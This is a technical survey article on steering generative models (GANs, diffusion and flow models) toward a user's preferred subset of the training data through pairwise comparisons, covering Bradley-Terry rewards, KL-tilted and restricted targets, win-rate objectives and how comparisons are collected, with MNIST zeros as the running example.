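# Steering a generative model toward the part of its training data a user prefers, using pairwise comparisons

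## The task and the ideas it rests on

A generative model is a neural network that produces new samples, such as images or gene sequences, resembling its training data. The usual method trains a model to reproduce all of that data in its original proportions, but many users want only part of it. For example, a biologist with a database of several thousand gene sequences may want only sequences that code for antimicrobial peptides, small proteins active against bacteria, viruses and fungi. Preference-guided generation shifts a model toward the part a user prefers, guided only by the user's judgements that one sample is better than another.

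*Differential-Critic GAN* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as learning a generator whose distribution, $p_\theta$, equals $p_d$, the distribution of the subset of the data that the user prefers. The inputs are training samples drawn from a data distribution, $p_r$, and a collection $S$ of comparisons. Each comparison is an ordered pair $(x_1, x_2)$ in which the user preferred $x_1$ to $x_2$, written $x_1 \succ x_2$. The comparisons need not include every training sample, so one can draw random pairs from part of the data and ask the user to pick the better of each.

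Behind the comparisons Yao and colleagues assume a hidden score $f(x)$ and a threshold $T$: the user wants a sample if $f(x) > T$. The data distribution is then a mixture,

$$p_r(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_d(x) + \alpha\,p_u(x),$$

where $p_u$ is the distribution of the unwanted samples and $\alpha$ is their share. Earlier methods needed both $f$ and $T$ in hand, because they began by sorting the data into wanted and unwanted. Comparisons give only the order of the scores. A user who prefers 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 has not revealed where the acceptable digits stop, so $S$ alone does not pin down $p_d$. Whoever designs the method has to decide how far along the ordering the generator should go.

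The task also differs from editing a single picture, because the user wants a generator that makes the right sort of thing by default. Yao's doctoral thesis, *Deep Generative Models with Human Preferences* (2023), separates dataset-level generation, where the model's whole output shifts, from instance-level generation, where the user starts from one image and changes, say, its smile. Most familiar controls are closer to the second kind. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) analyses 51 interactive systems, whose controls include text prompts, sliders, sketching, dragging and editing by example, and with these a user directs one image at a time.

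### Why compare instead of label

If the user could label every training sample, the simplest approach would be to train only on the good ones. Yao uses smiles to show why labelling can be difficult. Many faces fall between smiling and not smiling, and people hesitate to give them a yes-or-no label, though they can still put a few faces in order of how much they smile. Yes-or-no labels also erase the differences among smiling faces, which may be what the user cares about. The thesis similarly orders shoes by how "open" and how comfortable they look.

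Labelling also takes more knowledge than comparing. A person who labels faces "young" consistently needs a standard that covers faces of all ages, which Yao and colleagues call global knowledge. Saying which of two faces looks younger takes only local knowledge, of the two faces themselves. They borrow another example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Nobody has a ready formula for judging from a robot's sensor readings how well it has cleaned a table, but someone who watches two attempts can say which went better. Similarly, an expert may be able to compare two candidate gene sequences for a desired property when no objective test for it exists.

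Christiano and colleagues found that people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. In *Differential-Critic GAN*, Yao and colleagues derived their comparisons of digits and faces from class labels and classifiers, and their comparisons of genes from a program that predicts antimicrobial activity. Because no person made these comparisons, the results concern what a generator can learn from clean comparisons, not whether people find them easy to supply.

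The same group later widened the kinds of preference a generator can learn from. *Generative Adversarial Ranking Nets* (2024), by Yao, Pan and colleagues, covers preferences over continuous as well as discrete properties, and over several properties at once.

### The running example: more zeros, please

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Yao and colleagues trained on 50,000 of them, of which 4,950, or 9.9%, are zeros. Their imaginary user prefers smaller digits, so the user picks a 3 over a 7 and a zero over any other digit. They take the zeros as the preferred subset, so $p_d$ is the distribution of handwritten zeros and $\alpha$ is 0.901.

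The measure of success here is the desired share, the percentage of generated samples that belong to the preferred subset. A generator that faithfully reproduces the data scores about 9.9%. The aim is to get close to 100% while keeping the zeros legible and as varied as handwritten zeros.

Even this small dataset contains about 1.25 billion possible pairs, so any real user will judge only a tiny fraction of them. If the pairs are random, about 19% include at least one zero. The others still help, because choosing a 3 over a 7 suggests that the user prefers smaller digits, though not that they prefer zero most.

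### Generators, GANs and the Wasserstein critic

A generator $G$ turns random noise into a sample. In the digit experiments, the noise $z$ is a list of 128 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and $G(z)$ is an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The distribution of the samples $G$ produces is $p_\theta$. One can sample from $p_\theta$, but there is no usable formula for the probability of a particular image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model implicit.

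A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between the two networks, improving the discriminator's guesses and then adjusting the generator so that the guesses go wrong. Writing $D(x)$ for the discriminator's raw output and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the objective is

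$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}[\log \sigma(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log(1-\sigma(D(x)))].$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_r(x)/(p_r(x)+p_\theta(x))$. If the generator's distribution $p_\theta$ matches the data distribution $p_r$, this output is one half everywhere and the generator needs no further correction.

A user's preference needs special treatment because ordinary GAN training would reverse a shift toward the preferred images, even if those images were perfect. If the generator drew perfect zeros half the time, for example, then by this formula the best discriminator would give each one a probability of $0.099/(0.099+0.5)$, about 0.17, of being real. Further training would then make the generator draw fewer zeros.

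GAN training is also, as Lai and colleagues put it, notoriously unstable. The Wasserstein GAN is a more stable variant, and the one on which Yao and colleagues built. It replaces the discriminator with a critic, which gives each sample a score that can be any number. The objective becomes a difference of two averages:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[D(x)].$$

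Critic updates widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, while generator updates narrow it by making the generated samples score higher. If a batch of real digits averages 3.0 and a batch of generated ones averages 1.2, the estimated gap is 1.8. Yao and colleagues ran five critic updates for every generator update so that the critic's estimate stayed current as the generator changed.

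For the gap to be meaningful, the critic must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two samples differ by no more than the distance between the samples. Otherwise the critic could double the gap by doubling every score. Under this restriction, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike measures that compare ratios of probabilities, this distance stays informative even when the two distributions do not overlap, as when early outputs look like no digit.

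None of this involves the user, and the critic's objective treats a real seven and a real zero equally as real data. Yao and colleagues' method adds a ranking loss that also trains the critic's scores to agree with the user's pairwise comparisons.

### Diffusion and flow models

GANs no longer dominate image generation, and many later methods for learning from preferences start from diffusion or flow models. To train a diffusion model, one adds a known amount of random noise to a real sample and has the network estimate that noise. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, and the amount of noise varies from almost none to so much that nothing of the original remains. To generate a sample, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step. Coarse structure appears before detail.

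A flow model is closely related to a diffusion model and learns velocities. In a common version, each training step takes a point on the straight line between a noise sample and a data sample, and fits the network to the direction of travel from noise to data at that point. Generation follows the learned velocities from noise to data by solving a differential equation numerically. Lai and colleagues show that diffusion and flow models rest on the same mathematics. Both need many network evaluations per sample, while a GAN needs one, but the gradual process can be steered along the way. Like a GAN, either model trained on the digits in the usual way would draw a zero about one time in ten, whatever the user prefers.

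### From comparisons to rewards

Most methods for using comparisons give each sample a number, its reward, with higher meaning more preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links rewards to choices:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+e^{r(x_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big).$$

Say a zero has reward 2.0 and a seven has 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that the user picks the zero 82% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

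In practice the rewards are unknown, so one trains a network to output $r(x)$ by minimising $-\log P$ of the user's choices. In the case above, the loss is 0.20 if the user chooses the zero and 1.70 if they choose the seven, so a surprising choice changes the rewards more than an expected one.

The formula assumes that people waver between close alternatives and almost never get an easy case wrong. Real judges also make mistakes on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps any predicted probability at or below 95%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, cautions that a method that does not model its judges' irrationality or systematic biases may infer their preferences poorly. The digit user, by contrast, never errs, and the Bradley-Terry model can match that perfect consistency only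 by letting reward differences grow without limit.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

A steered generator should move toward what the user prefers without losing what the original model got right, so one needs a way to measure the movement. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

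With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise.

If $q$ is the digit data and $p$ is a generator that produces only zeros, with the same variety of zeros as in the data, then each zero is $1/0.099$, or about 10.1, times as likely under $p$ as under $q$. The divergence is therefore $\log 10.1$, about 2.31 nats. A generator that draws zeros half the time and the other digits in their original proportions to one another has a divergence of only 0.52 nats.

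Swapping the arguments changes the divergence. From the data to the zeros-only generator, it is infinite, because the data contain nines and the generator gives them probability zero. Lai and colleagues explain that maximum-likelihood training minimises the divergence in this direction, which forces a model to put some probability wherever there is data. This objective therefore rules out a generator that produces only zeros, even when that is what the user wants.

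Steering methods generally use the first direction. They treat the generator before steering as a reference model, raise the average reward, and penalize each nat of divergence from the reference. The best trade-off is a tilted distribution, which makes samples with higher reward more likely but keeps some probability on everything the reference model could produce.

### Early work, 2017 to 2019

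Some of the components predate the 2021 formulation. The oldest projects that used them are now outdated, both in the size of their models and in the tasks they gave those models, but later methods reuse their parts.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a network that assigned rewards based on these choices, and trained the agent by reinforcement learning to collect those rewards. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which no one had written a reward. Unlike a generator, whose output has to stay varied, the agent only had to behave well, so a single reliable backflip would do.

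In *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to a GAN that produced small landscape images. They wanted its images to draw more positive reactions, such as clicks or good ratings. They trained a network on 1,000 images to predict the reaction rate, froze it, and added its prediction to the generator's objective. Instead of collecting comparisons, they simulated reaction rates for single images, using formulas based on colour or on the internal activity of an image classifier. The rates rose for most of these formulas, but for those based on the classifier, the researchers could not tell whether the images had improved or only exploited the classifier's quirks. The tuned generators also tended to produce fewer kinds of image, which Lampinen and colleagues attributed to the heavy weight they gave the predicted reaction.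 This is an early, partial case of diversity collapse, in which outputs become nearly alike while the reward stays high.

*Constrained Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (Heim, 2019) uses pairwise comparisons at generation time. A user gives the trained generator one or more instructions of the form "more like image A than image B", sees the result, and adds further instructions. In a test on MNIST, with instructions constructed by a program rather than a person, the outputs violated 9.3% of the instructions when there was one and 7.3% when there were ten. Someone must also define "like" beforehand by supplying a map on which distances represent similarity. Heim used a learned map for digits, attributes such as beards and eyeglasses for faces, and colour for shoes. Most shoes in the collection were black, brown or white, so training on instructions drawn evenly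 from it would have made other colours hard to reach, a difficulty that recurs whenever the preferred samples are scarce. Heim therefore built many of the training instructions around individual colours.

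## Choosing the distribution to aim for

A user who prefers zeros may want a generator that draws only zeros, or one that draws mostly zeros and sometimes a one or a two. The choice between these target distributions affects how far the generator has to move, how much variety remains, and what the designer must know besides the comparisons. Most methods restrict the data to samples above a threshold, tilt the data toward higher rewards, or mix classes in chosen proportions. For simplicity, suppose the reference model has learned the training data perfectly, so that $p_{\text{ref}} = p_r$.

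### Restricting the data

The restricted distribution keeps every sample whose reward exceeds a threshold $T$, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p_r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)>T]}{P_{p_r}(r>T)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $T$ lies between the reward for zeros and the reward for ones, the denominator is 0.099 and the result is $p_d$, the zeros-only distribution that Yao and colleagues wanted to learn.

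Restricting the distribution to zeros keeps the proportions of different kinds of zeros the same. If the data contain two round zeros for every slanted one, so does the target. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, among all distributions that produce only acceptable samples, the restricted one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. That divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the share of the original distribution that is acceptable, or 2.31 nats for zeros.

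However, training a generator directly toward this target is rarely possible. Steering methods usually minimise the divergence from the generator to the target, which is infinite if the generator gives any probability to a forbidden sample. Maximum-likelihood training on the acceptable samples avoids this problem, but someone has to identify those samples first.

### Tilting toward higher reward

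Instead of a cutoff, the designer can set a price for leaving the reference model. The objective for a candidate distribution $q$ is its average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ makes each nat of movement more expensive. To find the best $q$, write the divergence as an average over $q$ and take $-\beta$ outside:

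$$J(q) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r(x)/\beta}]$, gives the tilted distribution

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

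The first term does not depend on $q$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $q = p_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution $p_\beta$ is the only maximiser of $J$. If no setting of the network produces $p_\beta$ exactly, maximising $J$ finds the distribution with the smallest divergence to $p_\beta$ among those the network can produce.

Suppose every zero has a reward $\Delta$ higher than every other digit. The share of zeros in the tilted distribution is then

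$$s = \frac{0.099\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{0.099\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 0.901},$$

and moving there from the reference costs

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\beta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = s\ln\frac{s}{0.099} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.901}.$$

| Share of zeros | Required $\Delta/\beta$ | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.21 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 4.41 | 1.77 |
| 99% | 6.80 | 2.23 |
| 100% | no finite value | 2.31 |

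Raising the share of zeros from 99% to 100% adds only 0.08 nats, but no finite tilt can reach 100%. The maximum is 2.31 nats because zeros are rare in the training data, and it is higher when the preferred data are rarer.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the share of acceptable samples the reference model already produces. With a reward of 1 for acceptable samples and 0 for the rest, Dymetman calculates that raising this share to 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if it starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target share first, then solving for $\beta$ using a starting share estimated from a batch of reference samples.

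With graded rewards, the tilt favors each digit over those with lower rewards. If all ten digits were equally common and the reward fell by 1 with each step from 0 to 9, a $\beta$ of 1 would give about 63% zeros, 23% ones and 9% twos. If tidy zeros score higher than scrawled ones, the generator will also draw more of the tidy ones, which the user may not have intended.

### Mixing classes

If the data fall into known classes, the designer can choose the proportions directly. With $p_k$ for the distribution of class $k$ and weights $w_k$ that sum to one, the target is

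$$p_w(x) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(x).$$

If class $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and $w_k$ of the mixture, the mixture's KL divergence from the data is $\sum_k w_k \ln(w_k/\pi_k)$. Changing the distribution of images within a class would increase this divergence, so the mixture has the smallest KL divergence of any distribution with the same class shares. For two classes with one reward each, the mixture and the tilted distribution are the same. For example, the $\Delta/\beta = 4.41$ row of the table is a mixture of 90% zeros and 10% other digits, with the images in each group distributed as they are in the data.

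A mixture also need not follow the user's ordering. For example, a mixture can be half zeros and half eights, but no tilt toward smaller digits would produce it, because a tilt raises sevens more than eights. The weights can come from the user or, in a ranking game, from how the designer sets up the ranking. Either way, someone has to define the classes, and a property such as how comfortable a shoe looks may not have any.

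### When the pull is too strong

As $\beta$ shrinks, the tilted distribution approaches the restricted one if rewards take only two values. If a single sample has the highest reward, the tilted distribution instead concentrates on that sample. A reward network seldom gives two images exactly the same score, so making $\beta$ very small to get as many zeros as possible would repeatedly produce the one zero that the network scores highest.

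Removing the penalty is no better. With two-valued rewards, a generator that repeats one perfect zero then gets the same expected reward as one that draws every kind of zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the objective. Under idealised training on expected reward, the log of the probability ratio between two outcomes changes at a rate proportional to their reward difference, so the ratio grows exponentially. The paper's correction leads to a target in which an outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. That target fits comparison data badly, because adding a constant to every reward changes the target but none of the predicted choices. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability ratio of 4 to 1, but adding 10 to both gives 12 to 10.5.

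Even a moderate penalty can fail if the network cannot represent the target. Dymetman built a small example from sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was valid if its first and last symbols matched, which made nine of the 27 possible sequences valid. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not reliably match the last symbol to the first. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three valid sequences, 000, 111 and 222, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Another model in the same family came closer to the restricted distribution. Its total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event) was about 0.37, while strong tilting ended near 0.67. The example shows how collapse can happen, but it is too small to show how often collapse happens in image generators.

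### What comparisons leave open

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on reward differences, so comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. This does not affect the tilted distribution, because a constant added to every reward cancels when we divide by $Z$. The restricted distribution, however, needs the threshold, which the designer must get some other way, for instance by asking the user to name a borderline sample that every acceptable sample should score above.

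The comparisons must also connect the samples. If the user compares the digits 0 to 4 only with one another, and likewise 5 to 9, the comparisons don't determine the reward gap between the two groups.

The fitted gap depends on how consistently the user chooses, as well as on their taste. If a user picks zeros over other digits 82% of the time, the fitted gap is 1.5, and a $\beta$ of 0.34 makes 90% of the samples zeros. Another user with the same taste who chooses more consistently might pick zeros 95% of the time. The gap is then 2.94, and the same $\beta$ makes 99.8% of the samples zeros.

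If the user is perfectly consistent, the gap becomes infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the tilted distribution then gives zero probability to an option that always loses, whatever the value of $\beta$. The imaginary digit user would therefore end up with a generator that produces only zeros, even if the designer had set $\beta$ to keep some of the other digits.

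Small samples produce the same effect even with ordinary people, who choose inconsistently. If a person has an 80% chance of choosing one option, that option will win three comparisons out of three about half the time, and its fitted probability will then be 1. Azar and colleagues suggest that using a separate reward network partly avoids this because training stops, or regularisation intervenes, before the network's outputs grow very large, and that this imperfect fit to the comparisons helps keep the generator near the reference. Direct preference optimisation lacks that protection because it trains the generator on pairs without a reward network.

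Their remedy is to replace the reward with the win rate, the chance that a sample beats another drawn at random from a comparison distribution $\mu$:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,P(x\succ\mu)\right).$$

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so $\beta$ still controls how strongly the target distribution favors preferred samples. For example, suppose the user always prefers the smaller of two digits. If all ten digits are equally common and a tie counts as half a win, zeros have a win rate of 0.95, ones 0.85, and so on down to 0.05 for nines.

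The drawback is that the target now depends on which samples the user sees, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows by separating the effect of the comparison distribution from that of the reference model. If the user compares only zeros and ones, in equal numbers, their win rates become 0.75 and 0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the user's taste hasn't changed. Azar and colleagues prove that their training loss has a unique minimum when the comparisons cover everything the reference model can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real data almost never provide enough constraints, so the loss controls the ratios within pairs but doesn't keep the whole model near the reference.

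### Reading preferences as a density

The targets so far treat preference as a reward to add to a reference model. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, propose that the annotator, the person making the comparisons, already holds a probability distribution $p^*$ over samples and chooses according to it:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2) = \frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_1)+p^*(x_2)}.$$

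This is the Bradley-Terry model with $r(x) = \log p^*(x)$. Fitting a reward therefore recovers the annotator's log-density, up to a constant, if the compared pairs cover the whole space. In a one-dimensional test with 32,768 simulated comparisons, a small network recovered a density with two peaks.

On this view, one could train the generator to match $p^*$ without using $\beta$ or the reference model. But for images, comparisons between pairs of digits give no information about $p^*$ on images that are not digits, which are far more numerous. In practice, the reference model keeps the generator from producing them.

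The distribution that training converges to also depends on the rule we assume the annotator follows. Dumoulin and colleagues show that if the annotator follows the formula above, direct preference optimisation converges to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,p^*(x)^{1/\beta}$, normalised. If the annotator instead judges how much a sample improves on what the reference model would produce, the same training converges to $p^*$ itself. Both assumptions can fit the same comparisons, so we cannot tell from the data which is right.

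It is also doubtful that people prefer whatever they would be most likely to produce. A long sentence has a lower probability than a short one because the total probability is divided among more long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues used a language model trained only on long sentences as an annotator. Under the rule above, it preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities for length reduced this to 5%. The same problem would arise for gene sequences of varying length.

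Pooling several people's answers violates the assumption of a single density. In another of their simulations, one annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee, and the dataset does not record who made each choice. The fitted model produces lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wants. This problem does not arise when a single annotator likes both extremes.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, developed the density view into a method for diffusion models. One might hope to learn $p^*$ by training on the winners of the comparisons. But winners reflect the samples on offer as well as the preference. In the digit data, a zero wins every pair that contains one, yet zeros make up only about 19% of the winners. Mikkola and colleagues found an exact correction. When the offered samples are uniform over the space,

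$$\nabla\log p^*(x) = \tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_w(x),$$

where $p_w$ is the density of winners and $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. (The "score" in the paper's title is this gradient, not a reward.) The two gradients point the same way at every $x$, and the positive factor $\tau(x)$ corrects the length. The method trains a diffusion model on winners and losers, estimates $\tau$ from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, and generates samples by following the corrected gradient with added noise.

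With 1,000 simulated comparisons per dimension, the method beat an earlier one on most tests in 2 to 16 dimensions. On a target shaped like two crescents, it cut the Wasserstein distance to the target from 1.29 to 0.44. Digit images, however, have 784 dimensions. Mikkola and colleagues also warn that sharp estimates become nearly impossible when the target occupies a much smaller region than the samples offered for comparison. Recovering the target exactly also requires knowing how noisy the annotator's choices are.

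*Beyond RLHF* (2025) criticises the tilted distribution using a related assumption, that users choose according to the target model's own probabilities raised to a power $\gamma$. If $\beta$ is fixed, the penalty holds the generator near the reference, so it never fully reaches the target, however many comparisons are used. If $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the generator collapses. To fix this, the paper adds a bonus, weighted by $\gamma$, for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With the reference penalty removed, the best distribution is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\gamma}$, which under the paper's assumption is exactly the target. The paper proves that the error then falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons.

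The designer still has to choose $\gamma$, because a flat target with a large $\gamma$ and a sharp one with a small $\gamma$ predict the same choices. In a summarisation test with a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, summaries from the model trained with the corrected objective beat human-written ones 84% of the time, compared with 82% for the usual objective. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73% and 72%. These gains are too small to show that the usual target is badly wrong in practice.

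### Judging the target by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from how a generator is evaluated instead of from a hidden density. They require that a generator's grade rise with the probability that the user prefers its output to a competitor's, and that the grade of a mixture of generators be the weighted average of their grades. They prove that the only grade meeting both conditions is the win rate, or a version of it that averages an increasing function of each preference probability. Different functions give different tilted targets. The log-odds function gives the usual reward tilt when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and leaving the probability unchanged gives Azar and colleagues' target.

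Under the averaging condition, the grade is an average over individual samples, so variety does not raise it. A model that repeats one perfect zero scores as well as one that produces the full range of equally good zeros. Any variety has to come from the penalty for moving away from the reference.

The framework also shows that one round of training on winners achieves little. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the trained model's win rate over the original is 0.5 plus twice the variance of the samples' win rates. For ten equally common digits, this is 0.665, while a model that generates only zeros would reach 0.95.

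### When the Bradley-Terry model fails

A user's real choices may not fit any set of rewards. For example, a user could prefer one shoe to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. Changing which pairs people see can therefore change the rewards. More data makes the rewards more stable without making them right. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not.

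Pukdee and colleagues also interpret the fitted reward differently. If the dataset pairs winners drawn from one distribution, $p_+$, with losers drawn independently from another, $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and the reward is $\log(p_+(x)/p_-(x))$. This reward equals the log-density of the winners only if the losers are uniform. If the losers come from the reference model, tilting the reference by this reward with $\beta = 1$ gives $p_+$.

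*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) drops the Bradley-Terry model and takes the distribution of preferred data as the target. The paper assumes, as Yao and colleagues do, that the reference distribution is a mixture of preferred and non-preferred data. If 9.9% of the mixture is preferred data, no sample can be more than 10.1 times as likely under the target as under the reference. Using this bound can keep training stable. Takahashi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the preferred distribution as data accumulate, if the network can represent that distribution.

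The guarantee's usefulness depends on how "preferred" is defined. If samples are labelled zero or not zero, the method aims at the restricted distribution. If the labels instead come from the winners and losers of random pairs, half the data count as preferred, so the bound is 2 and the method cannot double the share of zeros.

### One user, several targets

The disagreement is easiest to see with a single user who picks a zero over any other digit 82% of the time and has no preference among the rest. The same answers lead to very different generators:

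| Target | Share of zeros |
|---|---|
| Win-rate tilt, $\beta = 1$ | 13% |
| Distribution of winners | 16% |
| Reward tilt, $\beta = 1$ | 33% |
| Reward tilt, $\beta = 0.34$ | 90% |
| Restriction to zeros | 100% |

Much of the dispute is about the role of the reference model. *Beyond RLHF* treats it as a starting point that the generator should move away from as comparisons accumulate. For someone steering a generator toward part of its training data, the reference is also the best record of what varied, legible zeros look like, and a few thousand comparisons cannot replace it. That favours using a tilt, or a mixture with an explicit desired share, over trying to recover the user's density from scratch.

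The choice of formula may also matter less than how well training reduces the loss. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on two datasets, using three functions of the preference probability, four values of $\beta$ and three ways of estimating the user's choices. No function, value or estimate was consistently best, and using the true preference probabilities instead of estimates did not reliably help. How much each run reduced its own training loss predicted the final win rate better than any of these choices did. They measured only win rate, so their result doesn't show how much the target matters for variety.

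## Collecting the comparisons

Training samples are the easiest to compare because they all exist before training begins. A user can make all the comparisons in advance, and they stay valid however often the designer retrains the generator. In *Generative Adversarial Ranking Nets*, Yao and colleagues used only user preferences between training samples. Their method also ranks generated samples against real ones, but a fixed rule decides those rankings without a user's judgment. The rule puts the generated sample last when training the ranking network and first when training the generator.

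Comparisons of training samples can teach a reward network that the user prefers a zero to a seven, but not how to score a smudge that might be a zero or a six, and an untrained generator produces many smudges. Comparing generated samples teaches the network to score these images, but the designer needs new judgements as the generator changes. In *Differential-Critic GAN*, Yao and colleagues replaced training images with generated ones after every 200 generator updates and formed new pairs from the updated collection. The full digit run used about 95,300 pairs, which were judged by a digit classifier. One person would need roughly 80 to 130 hours to judge them all at three to five seconds per choice, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

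When Yao and colleagues limited the classifier to 5,000 queries, their generator still produced 99.7% zeros. Feedback GAN, an earlier method that retrains on the generated samples a selector accepts, produced 10.3% zeros with the same number of queries. However, each query returned the digit in one image, and 5,000 labelled images form millions of pairs. A person comparing two images supplies only one pair per answer, so this result doesn't show that 5,000 human comparisons would be enough.

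Machines can supply new judgements far faster than people can. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an image generator using a reward model that compared every pair of images in a group. With 16 images per group, each training step needed 480 calls to the reward model, and these calls took 22 seconds in total. A person would need 24 to 40 minutes to make the same judgements.

Users can also compare generated samples with real ones. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added 57,759 high-quality photographs to its data to mark the upper end of the quality scale. The photographs were captioned automatically, and image generators were given the captions so that both images in a pair showed the same subject. For the digit user, comparing a generated zero with a handwritten one would teach the reward network legibility, but not a preference for zeros. If people almost always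 choose the real image, the network may learn little more than how to tell real images from generated ones, which a GAN's critic already does.

Comparisons of generated samples also go out of date. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that as reinforcement learning made a generator's images more alike, the spread of an older reward model's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82. This left the reward model less able to separate good images from bad. *Linear-DPO* (2026) warns that comparisons of images from old generators can make newer generators worse, and keeps only 210,008 of the 1.17 million comparisons in one large dataset.

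### Pairs, lists or labels

Yes-or-no labels are an efficient way to collect comparisons when the category is as clear as the zeros. Labelling 100 digits that include ten zeros yields 900 preferences for a zero over another digit. But the labels do not rank the ten zeros against each other, and that ranking matters for properties that come in degrees. Parikh and Grauman (2011) proposed relative attributes, which place images on a scale instead of sorting them into two groups. In their tests, people were clearly better at identifying a particular image from descriptions based on relative attributes than from descriptions based on yes-or-no attributes.

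Ranked lists yield more pairs for the effort. With an efficient sorting procedure, ranking six images takes at most ten comparisons and gives 15 pairs, while ranking ten images takes at most 22 and gives 45. The annotators for *ImageReward* (2023), a reward model for generated images, rated several images for each text description and then ranked them. In two months they produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 descriptions, about 15 per description. But one misplaced image makes several pairs wrong. A ranking also forces the images into a single order, so it hides circular preferences, which Bradley-Terry rewards cannot represent.

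List length affected the result when Yao and colleagues trained generators on ranked digits. With lists of two to ten digits, the generator produced both zeros and ones, even at a setting meant to strongly favour the top class. With lists of seven to ten, it could produce only zeros. This is probably because the method treats the first item in any list as the best, and short lists often contain no zero. A list of seven different digits chosen at random includes a zero 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a list of two.

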